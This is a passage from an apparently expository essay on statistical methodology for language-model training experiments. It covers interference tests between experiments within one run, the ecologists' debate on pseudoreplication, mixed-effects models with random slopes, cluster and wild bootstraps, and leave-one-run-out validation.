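This only works if the experiments don't disturb each other. Write $Y_i^{S}$ for the outcome of experiment $i$ when the run contains the set $S$ of experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

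$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \stackrel{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others. The symbol in the middle means "has the same distribution as". The possible outcomes of an experiment, and their probabilities, must be the same whether it has the run to itself or shares it. A full check would involve all 1,024 combinations of ten experiments, with several runs of each to estimate the distributions.

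Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test that takes much less compute. They trained the original model's checkpoint from step 100,000 for 100 more steps, with the material for one experiment making up about 1% of the data, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment in turn, and once with all of them together. To see whether the method could detect interference, they first tried it on public benchmarks that they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on another, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant cross-effects among their own experiments.

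The test couldn't include the experiment on reciting unseen text, because that experiment depends on keeping certain texts out of the whole run, and 100 steps without them can't undo 100,000 steps of exposure. The test could also miss interference that builds up slowly, for a similar reason.

The threshold for a significant effect also depends on checkpoints from one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained for 2,000 steps without intervention, scored the model every 100 steps and built an interval from the range of the 20 results. They state that this is a valid 95% interval if the results are independent draws, but successive checkpoints are not independent. If a score drifts over the 2,000 steps, the interval will be too wide for a 100-step comparison, and small cross-effects will go unnoticed.

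Some of the ten experiments also lack replication within the run. To test how synthetic maths problems affect reasoning, Bordt and Pawelczyk compared the new model with the original, so they had one treated run and one control. The two runs share their starting weights and, apart from the inserted material, their batches, but comparing them still produces only one difference from one seed.

Even the well-randomised experiments measure a treatment's effect in only one model. Let $\tau$ be the average effect over all runs of the recipe, and $\tau + u$ the effect in this run. Adding conversations improves the estimate of $\tau + u$ but doesn't reveal how much $u$ varies from run to run. With another seed, the rare token might make conversations easier or harder to identify.

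Bordt and Pawelczyk's evidence that their results carry over comes from other runs. Five of their experiments repeat earlier studies that had trained their own models, and all five reproduced the main findings, though the effects were not always the same size. For example, when benchmark questions appeared in the training data, scores rose by about 1 point after 4 repetitions and by 19 points after 144, less than in the original study at a similar length of training.

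### Continuations from one checkpoint

The design of the interference test has wider uses. A researcher starts several continuations from one checkpoint and gives them different treatments. The continuations have the same history up to that checkpoint, so it can't explain a difference between them. They also need little compute, since eleven continuations of 100 steps add up to about 1% of a 100,000-step run. If each treatment gets several continuations with different data orders, the researcher can properly test what the treatment does to a model in that state.

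Any change to the batches slightly changes the course of training, so the control continuation should also have some of its text replaced, but with ordinary text.

The amount of data replaced also matters. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's trials, replacing 0.001% of the data generally had no measurable effect. Replacing 0.1% with maths problems raised accuracy on the easiest ones by 20 points. At 5%, the model's general prediction error began to rise, a sign that the treatment was affecting more than its target.

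All the continuations still start from the same checkpoint, so a hundred of them are a sample of one for any claim about checkpoints from other runs. This is why Marosi and Antal grouped their continuations by original run. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their test from step 1,000,000 of the same run and found a similar pattern, which shows that the result is stable over time in that run. They again found no cross-effects in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is better evidence that the result generalises because those models came from separate runs. However, the direct effect of the maths problems fell from 45.4 points in the small model to 18.2 and 7.6 in the larger ones, which already solved most of the problems and had less room to improve.

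### The ecologists' quarrel over replication

The broadest defence of unreplicated experiments comes from ecology. In *Logic of experiments in ecology*, Oksanen (2001) argued that the demand for replication leads researchers to run experiments that are too small. An ecologist who wants to know how predators shape a landscape can't run the experiment on ten landscapes, and so uses small enclosures instead. Rival theories may predict the same outcome in small enclosures, and when they do, adding more enclosures won't help to choose between them.

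Training involves the same trade-off. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran their ten experiments in models of four sizes, and only those with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve the synthetic maths problems. Training the smallest model, with 179 million parameters, from ten different seeds would have measured its performance very precisely but would not have shown that larger models gain this ability.

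Oksanen also argued that a single system can refute a theory that predicts how every system of a certain kind will behave, and can strongly support it if the prediction is bold enough. His examples are experiments on rocky shores in which ecologists removed a species they believed to be dominant and the rest of the community changed drastically, as predicted. The changes were far larger than the normal variation of such shores, so he saw no need for replication.

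He still wanted statistics in such studies, and he spelled out what they contribute. Let $p_e$ be the probability that sampling and measurement error alone would produce the observed difference, and $p_l$ the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would. The probability of the difference without any treatment effect is then

$$p_0 = p_e + p_l - p_e\,p_l$$

Repeated measurements reduce $p_e$, but the value of $p_l$ has to come from knowledge of the system. If $p_e$ is 0.001 and $p_l$ is 0.1, $p_0$ is 0.1009, and reducing $p_e$ to zero would only bring it down to 0.1. When someone compares two recipes with one run each, $p_l$ includes the chance that the seeds alone would produce the difference, so a hundred more checkpoints from those runs would barely change the conclusion.

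Hurlbert replied that the argument covers only a narrow class of experiments with very large effects. He also showed that a result is weak evidence for a theory if the theory predicted only its direction. As in his beetle example, a test with enough measurements will almost always find a significant difference between two units. If the treatment does nothing, that difference has a 50% chance of lying in the predicted direction, so a false theory will appear to be confirmed about half the time. With proper replication and a test at the 5% level, this would happen 2.5% of the time. One run per recipe is therefore a poor test of whether recipe A will score higher, but a good test of a prediction that it will score 40 points higher if seeds usually differ by about 4.

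Oksanen would rather fund many unreplicated experiments in different places and combine the results later, while Hurlbert doubted that pooling noisy estimates would teach anyone much. Oksanen's approach is statistically better for general claims about training, because a treatment's effect may differ between recipes as well as between seeds. Testing a treatment once on each of twenty recipes therefore gives a better estimate of its average effect across recipes than testing it ten times on each of two. But pooling only works if researchers also publish the runs in which the treatment showed no effect.

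In his rejoinder *The devil lies in details*, Oksanen accepted that the word "pseudoreplication" is fair when researchers present a contrast between two units as a statistically demonstrated effect of the treatment. He suggested calling unreplicated manipulations "experimental events", whose size and timing readers can judge for themselves. He wrote that before an experiment he observes how much his study systems vary without intervention, and then tests only predictions of much larger changes. Applying this procedure to a claim about a training recipe requires knowing how much untreated runs differ, which takes more than one run to find out.

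Oksanen and Hurlbert disagreed more about the word "pseudoreplication" itself. Oksanen complained that it gave referees "a blanket excuse for suppressing the publication" of papers they disliked, and asked them to name the specific statistical problem instead. Hurlbert defended the label but agreed that nobody should automatically reject an experiment because it lacks replicated treatments. A referee who cites pseudoreplication to reject a careful description of one training run is misusing Hurlbert's term.

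Schank and Koehnle criticized the whole concept of pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, published in a psychology journal. They argued that its core ideas rest on misunderstandings of statistical independence, control groups and statistical inference. Hurlbert (2010) responded with a list of twelve errors of fact or attribution in their commentary. Koehnle and Schank (2009) answered critics in *An Ancient Black Art*, maintaining that following the usual advice on independence can itself lead to problems in design and analysis.

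One of their objections is that averaging all the measurements from a unit into one number discards the variation within the unit. This doesn't affect the test of a treatment when every unit has the same number of measurements, because a nested analysis of variance, which keeps all the measurements and records which unit each came from, gives the same test. But a researcher who wants to know how scores change during a run needs that variation.

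## The case for keeping every checkpoint and modelling the dependence

Reducing each run to one number can hide large differences in how the runs learned. Suppose one run's score climbs steadily from 20 to 80, while another's stays at 20 for the first half of training and then jumps to 80. Both average 50, end at 80 and pass 50 at the halfway point. None of these summaries shows the difference between gradual and sudden learning, which may be the whole subject of the study.

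Some researchers therefore keep every checkpoint and fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates both what runs have in common and how much they differ.

### The model term by term

Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of checkpoint $j$ in run $i$, and let $t_{ij}$ be its time, usually the step count or its logarithm. The model is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t_{ij} + a_i + b_i t_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The first two terms describe the recipe. $\beta_0$ is the average score at time zero, and $\beta_1$ is the average change in score per unit of time. Statisticians call them fixed effects because they are the same for every run.

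The random intercept $a_i$ is how far run $i$ is above or below the average at time zero. The random slope $b_i$ is the difference between that run's rate of learning and the average rate, $\beta_1$. If $\beta_1$ is 0.3 and $b_i$ is 0.2, the run improves by 0.5 per unit of time. The model assumes that the random intercepts and slopes of all possible runs are normally distributed around zero, which is wrong if runs fall into two distinct groups. We estimate the variances of the intercepts and slopes, and usually also the correlation between them, since runs that start low may improve faster.

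What the intercept means depends on where time zero is set. If $t$ counts steps from the start of training, $a_i$ describes how runs differ before they have learned anything. Researchers often centre time, setting zero at the midpoint of training, so that $a_i$ describes how runs differ at that point.

The error $e_{ij}$ is the distance between a checkpoint and its run's line. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to lie on the same side of the line, so the model should let their errors correlate. In the simplest version, the errors of neighbours have a correlation of φ, those of checkpoints two places apart have φ², and so on. For a long run with evenly spaced checkpoints, this divides the effective number of checkpoints for estimating the run's average level by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.8, the divisor is 9, and 154 checkpoints give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Pythia's checkpoints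 are not evenly spaced, so the correlation has to depend on how much training separates two checkpoints, not on their positions in the list.

Researchers have proposed such models for machine learning since at least 2019. *DECoVaC* (2019) treats the random seed and the choice of training settings as random effects on test accuracy. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) gives the general form, in which the random effects are a sample from a larger population.

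A researcher needs more than one score per run to separate $b_i$ from $a_i$ and estimate how much runs differ in their rate of learning, which is sometimes more interesting than the average. If the average slope is 0.3 and slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs, about one run in six will get worse over time. An average can also hide differences between models. *DEPART* (2026) examines how the performance of seven language models in 54 languages depends on fertility, a measure of how finely a model's tokenizer splits a language's words. Tokenizers from different families penalise different languages, so the slopes have opposite signs and average out near zero. The study therefore gives each model its own slope.

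### Why a random intercept is not enough

A random intercept for each run accounts for the dependence when a claim is about the average level of a run, but not when it is about change over training. For claims about change, the independent unit is the run's slope, and a model with only a random intercept gives every run the same slope. Many researchers still include only the random intercept and assume that it is enough.

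In an invented example, a researcher trains 5 runs of one recipe and scores 20 checkpoints from each. She standardises time to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within every run. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs, and the estimated average slope is 0.3.

With a random intercept only, the model treats all 100 checkpoints as independent evidence about the slope. The standard error is

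$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.10$$

The slope is three standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 0.003. (In practice the neglected slope differences would end up in the errors and raise the standard error to 0.104, which changes little.)

With random slopes, the variance of the average slope has two parts. The differences between runs contribute 0.3²/5 = 0.018, and the checkpoint errors contribute 1/100 = 0.010. The standard error is therefore

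$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{5} + \frac{1}{100}} = 0.167$$

The slope is now 1.79 standard errors from zero. Five slopes leave 4 degrees of freedom for estimating their spread, so the p-value is about 0.15. The 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.76, whereas the intercept-only model gives 0.10 to 0.50.

The researcher could have reached the same answer without a mixed-effects model by fitting a line to each run and doing a t-test on the five slopes. The variance of each fitted slope is 0.14. Real differences between runs contribute 0.09, and checkpoint errors contribute 1/20 = 0.05. The standard error of the average slope is $\sqrt{0.14/5}$, again 0.167, with 4 degrees of freedom. The two methods agree because every run has the same number of checkpoints at the same times. Like any analysis of one number per run, the t-test remains valid if the errors within a run are correlated.

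Adding checkpoints from the same five runs would not be enough to support the claim, because even with an unlimited number, the standard error would fall only to 0.134 and the p-value to about 0.09. The intercept-only model also becomes more misleading as checkpoints are added. If the true average slope were zero, it would give a significant slope about 22% of the time with 20 checkpoints per run and about 60% with 154.

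Ecologists have measured the same problem in simulations. In *Conclusions beyond support*, Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2008) simulated 30 animals whose individual slopes averaged zero, measured each animal several times and fitted a model with only a random intercept. The false positive rate for the average slope was 23% in one set of simulations and about 10% in another, which used a different number of measurements per animal. Adding random slopes brought both rates down to about 5%. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports that, for one three-way interaction, an intercept-only model's false positive rate rose from 6.9% with 4 repetitions to 19.7% with 16, while the rate for a model with all the random slopes stayed between 4.6% and 6.2%.

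Schielzeth and Forstmeier also used real data from 30 pairs of zebra finches, whose eggs get larger over the laying sequence. They randomly assigned the pairs to two fictional treatments, so any difference in slope between the treatments was due to chance. The intercept-only model still found a significant difference in 8.5% to 35% of trials, depending on the clutch. For yolk colour, the range was 11% to 41%.

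In a mixed-effects model with random slopes, the degrees of freedom depend on how much the slopes differ between runs. They are close to the number of runs when slopes differ greatly, and close to the number of checkpoints when slopes hardly differ. Defenders of mixed-effects models regard this as the models' main advantage over the strict view, which counts only runs, because the data determine how much each checkpoint counts. The models also account for differences in the number of checkpoints per run. A t-test on slopes gives a run with 10 checkpoints the same weight as a run with 150, whereas a mixed-effects model gives more weight to the slope that is estimated more precisely.

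They can also improve the estimate for a single run. In the invented example, 64% of the variance among fitted slopes comes from real differences between runs (0.09 of 0.14) and the rest is noise. If one run's fitted slope is 0.9, the model moves it 36% of the way back to the average of 0.3, to about 0.69. A researcher who picks the fastest learner for closer study is then less likely to choose a run that looks fast only because of noise.

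The design determines which slopes belong in the model. *Choosing random effects terms in mixed models* (Bolker, 2024) describes the maximal model, which includes every random effect the design could identify with large enough samples. This model includes a slope on time for each run, because each run has checkpoints at many times. A run cannot have its own slope on recipe or model size, because it has only one of each. A balanced comparison of recipes does not require a mixed-effects model, and a referee quoted in PeerJ's *Review History*, citing Murtaugh, calls averaging each group first arguably better.

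### What goes wrong with few runs

The adjustment between counting runs and counting checkpoints depends on the estimated variance of the slopes, and five runs give a poor estimate. The model estimates this variance by taking the spread of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part expected from checkpoint errors. If the five fitted slopes happen to lie close together, nothing remains after the subtraction, and the estimate is exactly zero.

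In the invented example, the model estimates the standard deviation of the random slopes as zero about 16% of the time, although the true value is 0.3. With three runs, this happens about 30% of the time. When the estimate is zero, the model behaves as if it had no random slopes, with a standard error near 0.10 and more than 90 degrees of freedom. Extra checkpoints help here because they reduce the noise in each fitted slope. With five runs of 154 independent checkpoints each, a zero estimate occurs less than 1% of the time.

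Even when the estimated variance between groups is above zero, it is often too low. Schielzeth and Forstmeier warn that models with few individuals tend to underestimate the variance between them and give standard errors that are slightly too small. *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* reports that measuring more animals within each population did not make up for having only three populations, and that precision was arguably still poor with five. In *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, another simulation study, the estimated effects were right on average, but some 95% intervals from mixed-effects models contained the true value less than 95% of the time, especially with only 30 observations in total.

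A model needs random slopes if runs learn at different rates, but including them when runs learn at the same rate can distort the false positive rate. *Fixed or random?* simulated data from two to eight mountains, with temperature having the same effect on each. Only the model with an unnecessary random slope missed the intended false positive rate of 5%. With few runs, a researcher usually cannot tell from the data whether the runs learn at different rates.

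Software can make matters worse by treating the estimated variances as exactly known. In the invented example, comparing 1.79 with a normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.07, half the correct value. Højsgaard (2019), in *Inference in mixed models in R*, warns that the default tests in lme4, a widely used program for these models, suit large samples and can make effects look more significant than they are. Højsgaard also points out that a dataset can be large in one respect and small in another. For example, a thousand checkpoints from five runs are a large sample for estimating checkpoint errors but a small one for estimating differences between runs.

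Two standard corrections replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution. Satterthwaite's method works out how uncertain the squared standard error $V$ is and chooses the degrees of freedom to match:

$$\nu = \frac{2V^2}{\mathrm{Var}(V)}$$

The more uncertain $V$ is, the fewer degrees of freedom remain and the wider the interval becomes. Kenward and Roger's method also adjusts the standard error, which tends to be too small in unbalanced data because the model has to estimate the variances. In the balanced example, both methods give 4 degrees of freedom and leave the standard error at 0.167. Neither method helps much when the model estimates the slope variance as zero, because both start from that estimate.

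The researcher must make sure that her software applies a correction. *Mixed-effects regression tables*, a guide to the R package spicy, which formats results, explains that users get Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom only if they load the lmerTest add-on before fitting the model. Otherwise the table uses the normal distribution. Højsgaard suggests a parametric bootstrap as an alternative. In this method, the researcher simulates many datasets from a model with no effect, fits the full model to each and checks how often chance produces a result as large as the real one.

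### Resampling runs and using prior knowledge

A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole runs and which Krishnamachari also accepts, makes fewer assumptions about the form of the dependence. It keeps each run's checkpoints together, so their errors can be correlated in any way.

With few runs, bootstrap intervals are too narrow for two reasons. For $k$ runs, the spread among resampled averages is only $\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$ times the proper standard error, or 0.89 times for five runs. The usual interval also doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimated variance, as a t-distribution does. In the invented example, the half-width is about 0.29, compared with 0.46 from the t-test, and such an interval would contain the true slope only about 85% of the time.

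A wild cluster bootstrap keeps every run in every resample. The researcher fits the model with the average slope forced to zero and records how far each checkpoint falls above or below the fit. She then flips a coin for each run and, on tails, reverses the sign of all its differences. Adding the differences back to the fitted values produces a new dataset with the same dependence within runs and no true average slope. Repeating this many times and computing the test statistic each time shows how large it can get by chance.

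This method usually gives more reliable p-values than the ordinary cluster bootstrap when there are few runs, but five runs allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. Flipping every sign leaves the size of the statistic unchanged, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and even a very large effect can't reach the 5% level. With six runs, the minimum falls to 0.031. Researchers can remove this limit by replacing the signs with random multipliers that take more than two values, but this adds no information about how runs differ.

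A Bayesian analysis adds outside information about the variance. The researcher states in advance which values of the slope standard deviation are plausible, perhaps from similar models with many published seeds, and the analysis combines this prior distribution with the data. A prior that gives little weight to values near zero keeps the model from collapsing to an intercept-only model. If the researcher knew that the standard deviation was exactly 0.3, the half-width of the interval in the example would shrink from 0.46 to 0.33.

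| Method, applied to the invented example | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Random intercept only | 0.20 |
| Cluster bootstrap | about 0.29 |
| Random slopes, normal distribution | 0.33 |
| Random slopes, slope standard deviation known to be 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Random slopes with 4 degrees of freedom, or t-test on the five slopes | 0.46 |

With a prior on the standard deviation between runs, the researcher can calculate an interval from a single run. If the prior fixes that standard deviation at 0.3 and the run's fitted slope is 0.3, the interval is 0.3 ± 0.73. This is legitimate, but 64% of the variance used to calculate the interval comes from the prior, which the researcher can't check with only one run. The prior still has a large effect with five runs, so the researcher should report how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

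All these methods treat the test questions as fixed, but the Multi-Bootstrap resamples the questions as well as the runs. Sellam and colleagues devised it for the MultiBERTs, copies of the language model BERT trained from different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the MultiBERTs as 25 final models, with 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs.

For each resample, the researcher draws a set of seeds and a set of test questions, both with repeats allowed, and averages the scores of the chosen seeds on the chosen questions. If two recipes share seeds, she keeps each pair together. Every run answers the same questions, so an easy set raises all the scores at the same time. Resampling only the seeds would miss this. With $n_s$ seeds and $n_x$ questions, the variance of the average is approximately

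$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n_x}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between seeds and $\sigma_x^2$ the variance between questions. With the figures from the Greek fine-tuning study (4.4 points between seeds and about 1.7 from the questions), three seeds give a standard error of about 3.1 points and 25 seeds about 1.9. Further seeds could not bring it below 1.7 without more questions.

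The same procedure also works for whole learning curves if the researcher resamples seeds and keeps each seed's checkpoints together. Like any cluster bootstrap, it works poorly with few seeds. The 25 final MultiBERTs are enough, but the five runs with intermediate checkpoints are too few.

### Seeds as random effects in language-model studies

Few studies fit the seed as a random effect. Groups with several runs more often summarise across seeds at each checkpoint. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia and plotted the median and interquartile range of accuracy. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints and plotted averages across seeds with 95% intervals. These summaries avoid pseudoreplication because each run contributes one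 value at each step, but they do not test a trend over training.

Psycholinguists routinely use random effects for the people in their experiments. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) predicts human reading times from how improbable each word is under language models, and lets the strength of this relationship vary by reader. For the language models, it fits a separate regression to each seed and adjusts the later intervals for repeated measures across seeds.

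In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) give the clearest example of treating seed as a random effect. They studied how Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, learns to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words such as "lamb" (the animal or the meat). For each of 504 sentence pairs, they measured the distance between the model's internal representations of the ambiguous word the two sentences shared. Their measure of disambiguation was R², the share of variation in human relatedness judgements that these distances explained.

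They also tested word order, by comparing the probability the model gave to a normal phrase such as "wooden beam" with the probability of "beam wooden". The logarithm of this ratio is positive when the model prefers the normal order. Rivière and Trott measured both quantities at all 154 checkpoints of nine runs with different seeds, 1,386 checkpoints in total. In the notation used by lme4, their model was

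$$R^2 \sim \text{log ratio} + \text{log training step} + (1 \mid \text{seed})$$

The last term is a random intercept for each seed. The coefficient of the log ratio was 0.04, with a standard error of 0.001 and a p-value below 0.001. A regression on the log ratio alone fitted better than one on the training step alone, by more than 700 points on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. Rivière and Trott conclude that changes in word order strongly predicted changes in disambiguation.

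The model has no random slope and no correlated errors, so the standard error of 0.001 is almost certainly too small. If the coefficient varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.01, a quarter of its size, the standard error from nine seeds would be at least 0.0033. The AIC difference has a similar problem because it is calculated as if every checkpoint were new evidence. But the positive association probably remains significant. With 8 degrees of freedom, the average coefficient would lose significance only if the coefficient varied between seeds with a standard deviation above 0.05, which is larger than the average itself. That seems unlikely, as Rivière and Trott found the learning curves strikingly similar across seeds.

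Whether the two abilities are connected is less clear. Both rise sharply between about step 500 and step 2,000, and a smooth trend over training steps cannot account for a sudden jump. The two jumps reliably coincide across nine seeds under this recipe, but a better model of the dependence could not show that one helps cause the other.

Trott (2025) used a different approach in a companion paper, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He looked for attention heads, components that determine which earlier words influence the processing of the current one, that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, with 16 checkpoints per run, and reduced each run to three numbers: when this attention began to rise, how steeply it rose and how high it peaked. He then related each number to model size, with seed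 as a random intercept. In larger models, the attention rose earlier and more steeply, and peaked higher.

This analysis reduces the 576 checkpoints to 36 values for each measure, one per run, so repeated checkpoints cannot inflate the result. These values also keep some of the shape of each run's learning curve. But the runs cover only four model sizes, and nine seeds of one size are repeated observations of that size. If each size departs from a smooth trend in its own way, a claim about model size in general has closer to four observations than 36.

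Trott also compared every pair of runs to see what predicts similar learning curves, and analysed the correlations with an ordinary regression. The 36 runs form 630 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each run appears in 35 of them, so one unusual run would affect all 35.

### Can a mixed-effects model hide a lack of replication?

In *Mixed Models Offer No Freedom from Degrees of Freedom*, Arnqvist (2020) accepts that more sophisticated models have often improved data analysis in ecology and evolution, but warns that increased reliance on complex mixed models has brought pseudoreplication back "in a new flavor". Critics who suspect that researchers use mixed-effects models to disguise small samples make a stronger claim.

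The invented example shows how this can happen without intent to deceive. A paper may report 100 observations, a random effect for run and a p-value of 0.003. A referee may take the random effect as a sign that the researcher has dealt with the dependence, and so may not ask whether it covers the slopes. Schielzeth and Forstmeier surveyed 37 studies of maternal effects in birds, 18 of which used mixed-effects models on grouped data. Almost none of the 18 described their models clearly, and only two explicitly dealt with differences in slope, one by allowing correlated errors.

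Keough and Quinn (2023), in *Rigorous ecology needs rigorous statistics*, suspect that some of the misuse is deliberate. Relabelling a random effect as fixed typically gives other tests more degrees of freedom, and Keough and Quinn have the impression that researchers sometimes do this after the correct model has failed to produce a significant result. They recommend registering the design and statistical model in advance.

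By their criteria, seeds are random effects, because a researcher who repeated the study would probably use different seeds and she wants to generalise beyond the ones she has. If she enters the five runs as fixed effects with a common slope, she again gets a standard error of 0.10. That figure is right for a claim about the average slope of those five runs, because the differences between them are then part of what she is describing rather than error. If she presents the result as a property of the recipe, however, she is pseudoreplicating.

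Readers can often detect the problem from the degrees of freedom. If a study with five runs tests a slope with 94 degrees of freedom, it has counted checkpoints as independent observations. This may be valid if slopes hardly differ between runs, but five runs are weak evidence of that. Schielzeth and Forstmeier ask researchers to state whether their model has random slopes and to report how much the slopes vary, so that readers can judge for themselves.

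The choice between fixed and random is harder for larger groups, such as families of models. Keough and Quinn describe a seaweed recovery experiment that ecologists repeated on a second shore 10 kilometres away. The two shores could count as a random sample of similar shores, but it is unclear what population only two shores represent, so Keough and Quinn think it might be better to treat them as fixed. Similarly, a study with ten seeds each of Pythia and one other family can compare the two families, but two are too few to estimate how much a result would vary among families in general.

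## Do patterns found within runs hold in a new run?

A mixed-effects model estimates how much a relationship varies among the runs a researcher already has. She can also test the relationship directly by using it to predict a run that wasn't used to find it. The three views disagree about when this test is needed. On the strictest view, a pattern among the checkpoints of one run is only a hypothesis until it has held in other runs. Defenders of single runs ask for the test only when a claim goes beyond the run studied. Researchers who model the dependence between checkpoints expect a pattern to hold in a new run if its estimated slope varies little between runs.

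Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found a pattern in one run that did not hold in others. They trained a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, for a simulated game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. They saved 100 checkpoints from one run and used each to plan landings. The landing scores rose and then collapsed, although the model's prediction error kept falling. A statistic computed without playing the game had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the landing scores across checkpoints. If the 100 checkpoints were independent observations, that correlation would be about seven standard errors from zero. The first version of the paper proposed using the statistic to choose checkpoints. In other runs, the same correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

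### Leave-one-run-out, step by step

Suppose a researcher has $k$ runs and wants to know whether an internal measurement helps predict some outcome at each checkpoint of a new run. She can find out without training another run, by holding out each existing run in turn and testing the predictor on it.

1. She sets aside every checkpoint of one run.
2. From the other runs alone, she computes everything the predictor needs, including the regression coefficients and the means and standard deviations that put the features on a common scale.
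3. If the predictor has a setting to tune, such as the penalty in ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting), she tunes it by holding out each of the remaining runs in turn.
4. She predicts the outcome at every checkpoint of the run she set aside and records the average error.
5. She puts that run back, sets aside the next one and continues until every run has had its turn.

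Write $\hat f_{-i}$ for the predictor fitted without run $i$, and $x_{ij}$ for the features of checkpoint $j$ in that run. If the run has $m_i$ checkpoints, its error is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j \left| y_{ij} - \hat f_{-i}(x_{ij}) \right|$$

She calculates this error with and without the new measurement among the features, and subtracts. She then uses the $k$ differences, one for each run, to compute the average gain and its uncertainty. The differences are not fully independent, because any two of the fitted predictors share $k-2$ training runs. An interval from a handful of runs is therefore only approximate.

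A researcher can easily make the mistake of standardising the features over all the runs before splitting them, which lets data from the held-out run affect its own test. She also couldn't scale the features this way in practice, because a run that is still training has no final average.

The baseline features should include at least the step count, because otherwise a useless measurement can predict well in every run just by trending during training.

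### How a random split leaks

The usual way to test a predictor is to put a random fifth of the observations in a test set and fit the predictor on the rest. With ten runs of 154 checkpoints each, nearly every test checkpoint has a near-copy in the training set. A checkpoint other than the first or last in its run has two neighbours, and the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

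The predictor can do well in such a test by identifying which run each checkpoint came from. Suppose that 68% of the variance in scores lies between runs, as in the earlier calculation for late checkpoints. A predictor that identifies the run, perhaps from the size of the weights, and returns that run's average score will explain about 68% of the variance in the test set. It has no average to return for a new run, so it explains none of the variance there.

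Statisticians call this leakage, because the predictor gets information about the test set that it won't have in real use. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, gives two warning signs. The score is much higher when the researcher splits the data by record rather than by subject, and the features can identify the subject.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a study of software history, measured how much leakage can matter. Its model predicts which lines of code programmers will remove first. When the training and test sets contained lines from different files, the model ranked pairs of lines correctly 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But programmers often add lines to several files in one change, and those lines tend to last for similar lengths of time, so splitting by file put related lines in both sets.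 Keeping all the lines from each change in the same set lowered the figure to about 75%, and testing the model on later events lowered it to 72%.

Holding out whole runs doesn't guarantee a demanding test either. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns to handle new ones. They used a measure of the network's internal activity to predict how many steps remained until that transition. The measure explained 54% of the variance across 1,428 checkpoints pooled from ten runs, with an interval from 51% to 57%, about as wide as 1,428 independent observations would give.

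Truong and colleagues also held out each run in turn and reported an average error of only 3.2% in the predicted time of the transition. However, they measured this error at the last moment before the transition, when simply predicting that it was about to happen would have given almost no error. Transitions typically came after about 14,000 steps, so an error of 3.2% is roughly 460 steps.

### Runs that share a seed

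Holding out one run isn't enough if another run in the predictor's training set shares its seed. In a later study, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained small networks in pairs. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights and received the same batches in the same order. They differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training, so they were identical at step 0 and separated only gradually. If one is in the training set and the other is the test run, the predictor has already been trained on a run much like the one it is tested on. Truong therefore treats each pair as a seed block, a set of runs that enter or leave the training set together and count as one independent unit.

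Counting blocks instead of runs can make a sample much smaller. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests a grokking detector on 17 new runs, 5 of which grokked, and computes intervals by resampling runs. But the 17 runs used only four seeds, so by Truong's rule they count as four independent units.

Runs can also share a history without sharing a seed, as when one resumes from another's checkpoint. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, used 682 real training runs to build a forecasting test. They kept runs that resume or branch from one another on the same side of the split, and resampled them together when calculating uncertainty.

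Two runs with the same seed can turn out differently. In Smolyanskiy and Shock's experiments, training with one seed collapsed on one model of graphics card but not on another, with the same data and settings. There is still reason to keep such runs together, because they may be alike and the researcher usually can't tell in advance how much.

### A gain that did not carry over

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* used both kinds of split on related questions. It examines when in training a tiny disturbance makes a large difference. Each experiment starts from a checkpoint of a 77-million-parameter language model, changes the weights by one part in 100,000, and continues training the original and changed versions on the same batches. Two hundred steps after a change at step 2,000, the two versions' updates differed by 96% of their size, compared with only 4% after a change at step 4,000.

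The study proposes a sensitivity score to find the fragile checkpoints without running these continuations. The score measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects the next training step, accounting for the optimizer's memory of earlier steps. Simpler measurements already predict the outcome well, so it is unclear whether the score adds anything to them. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the final difference between updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate and 0.64 with the score.

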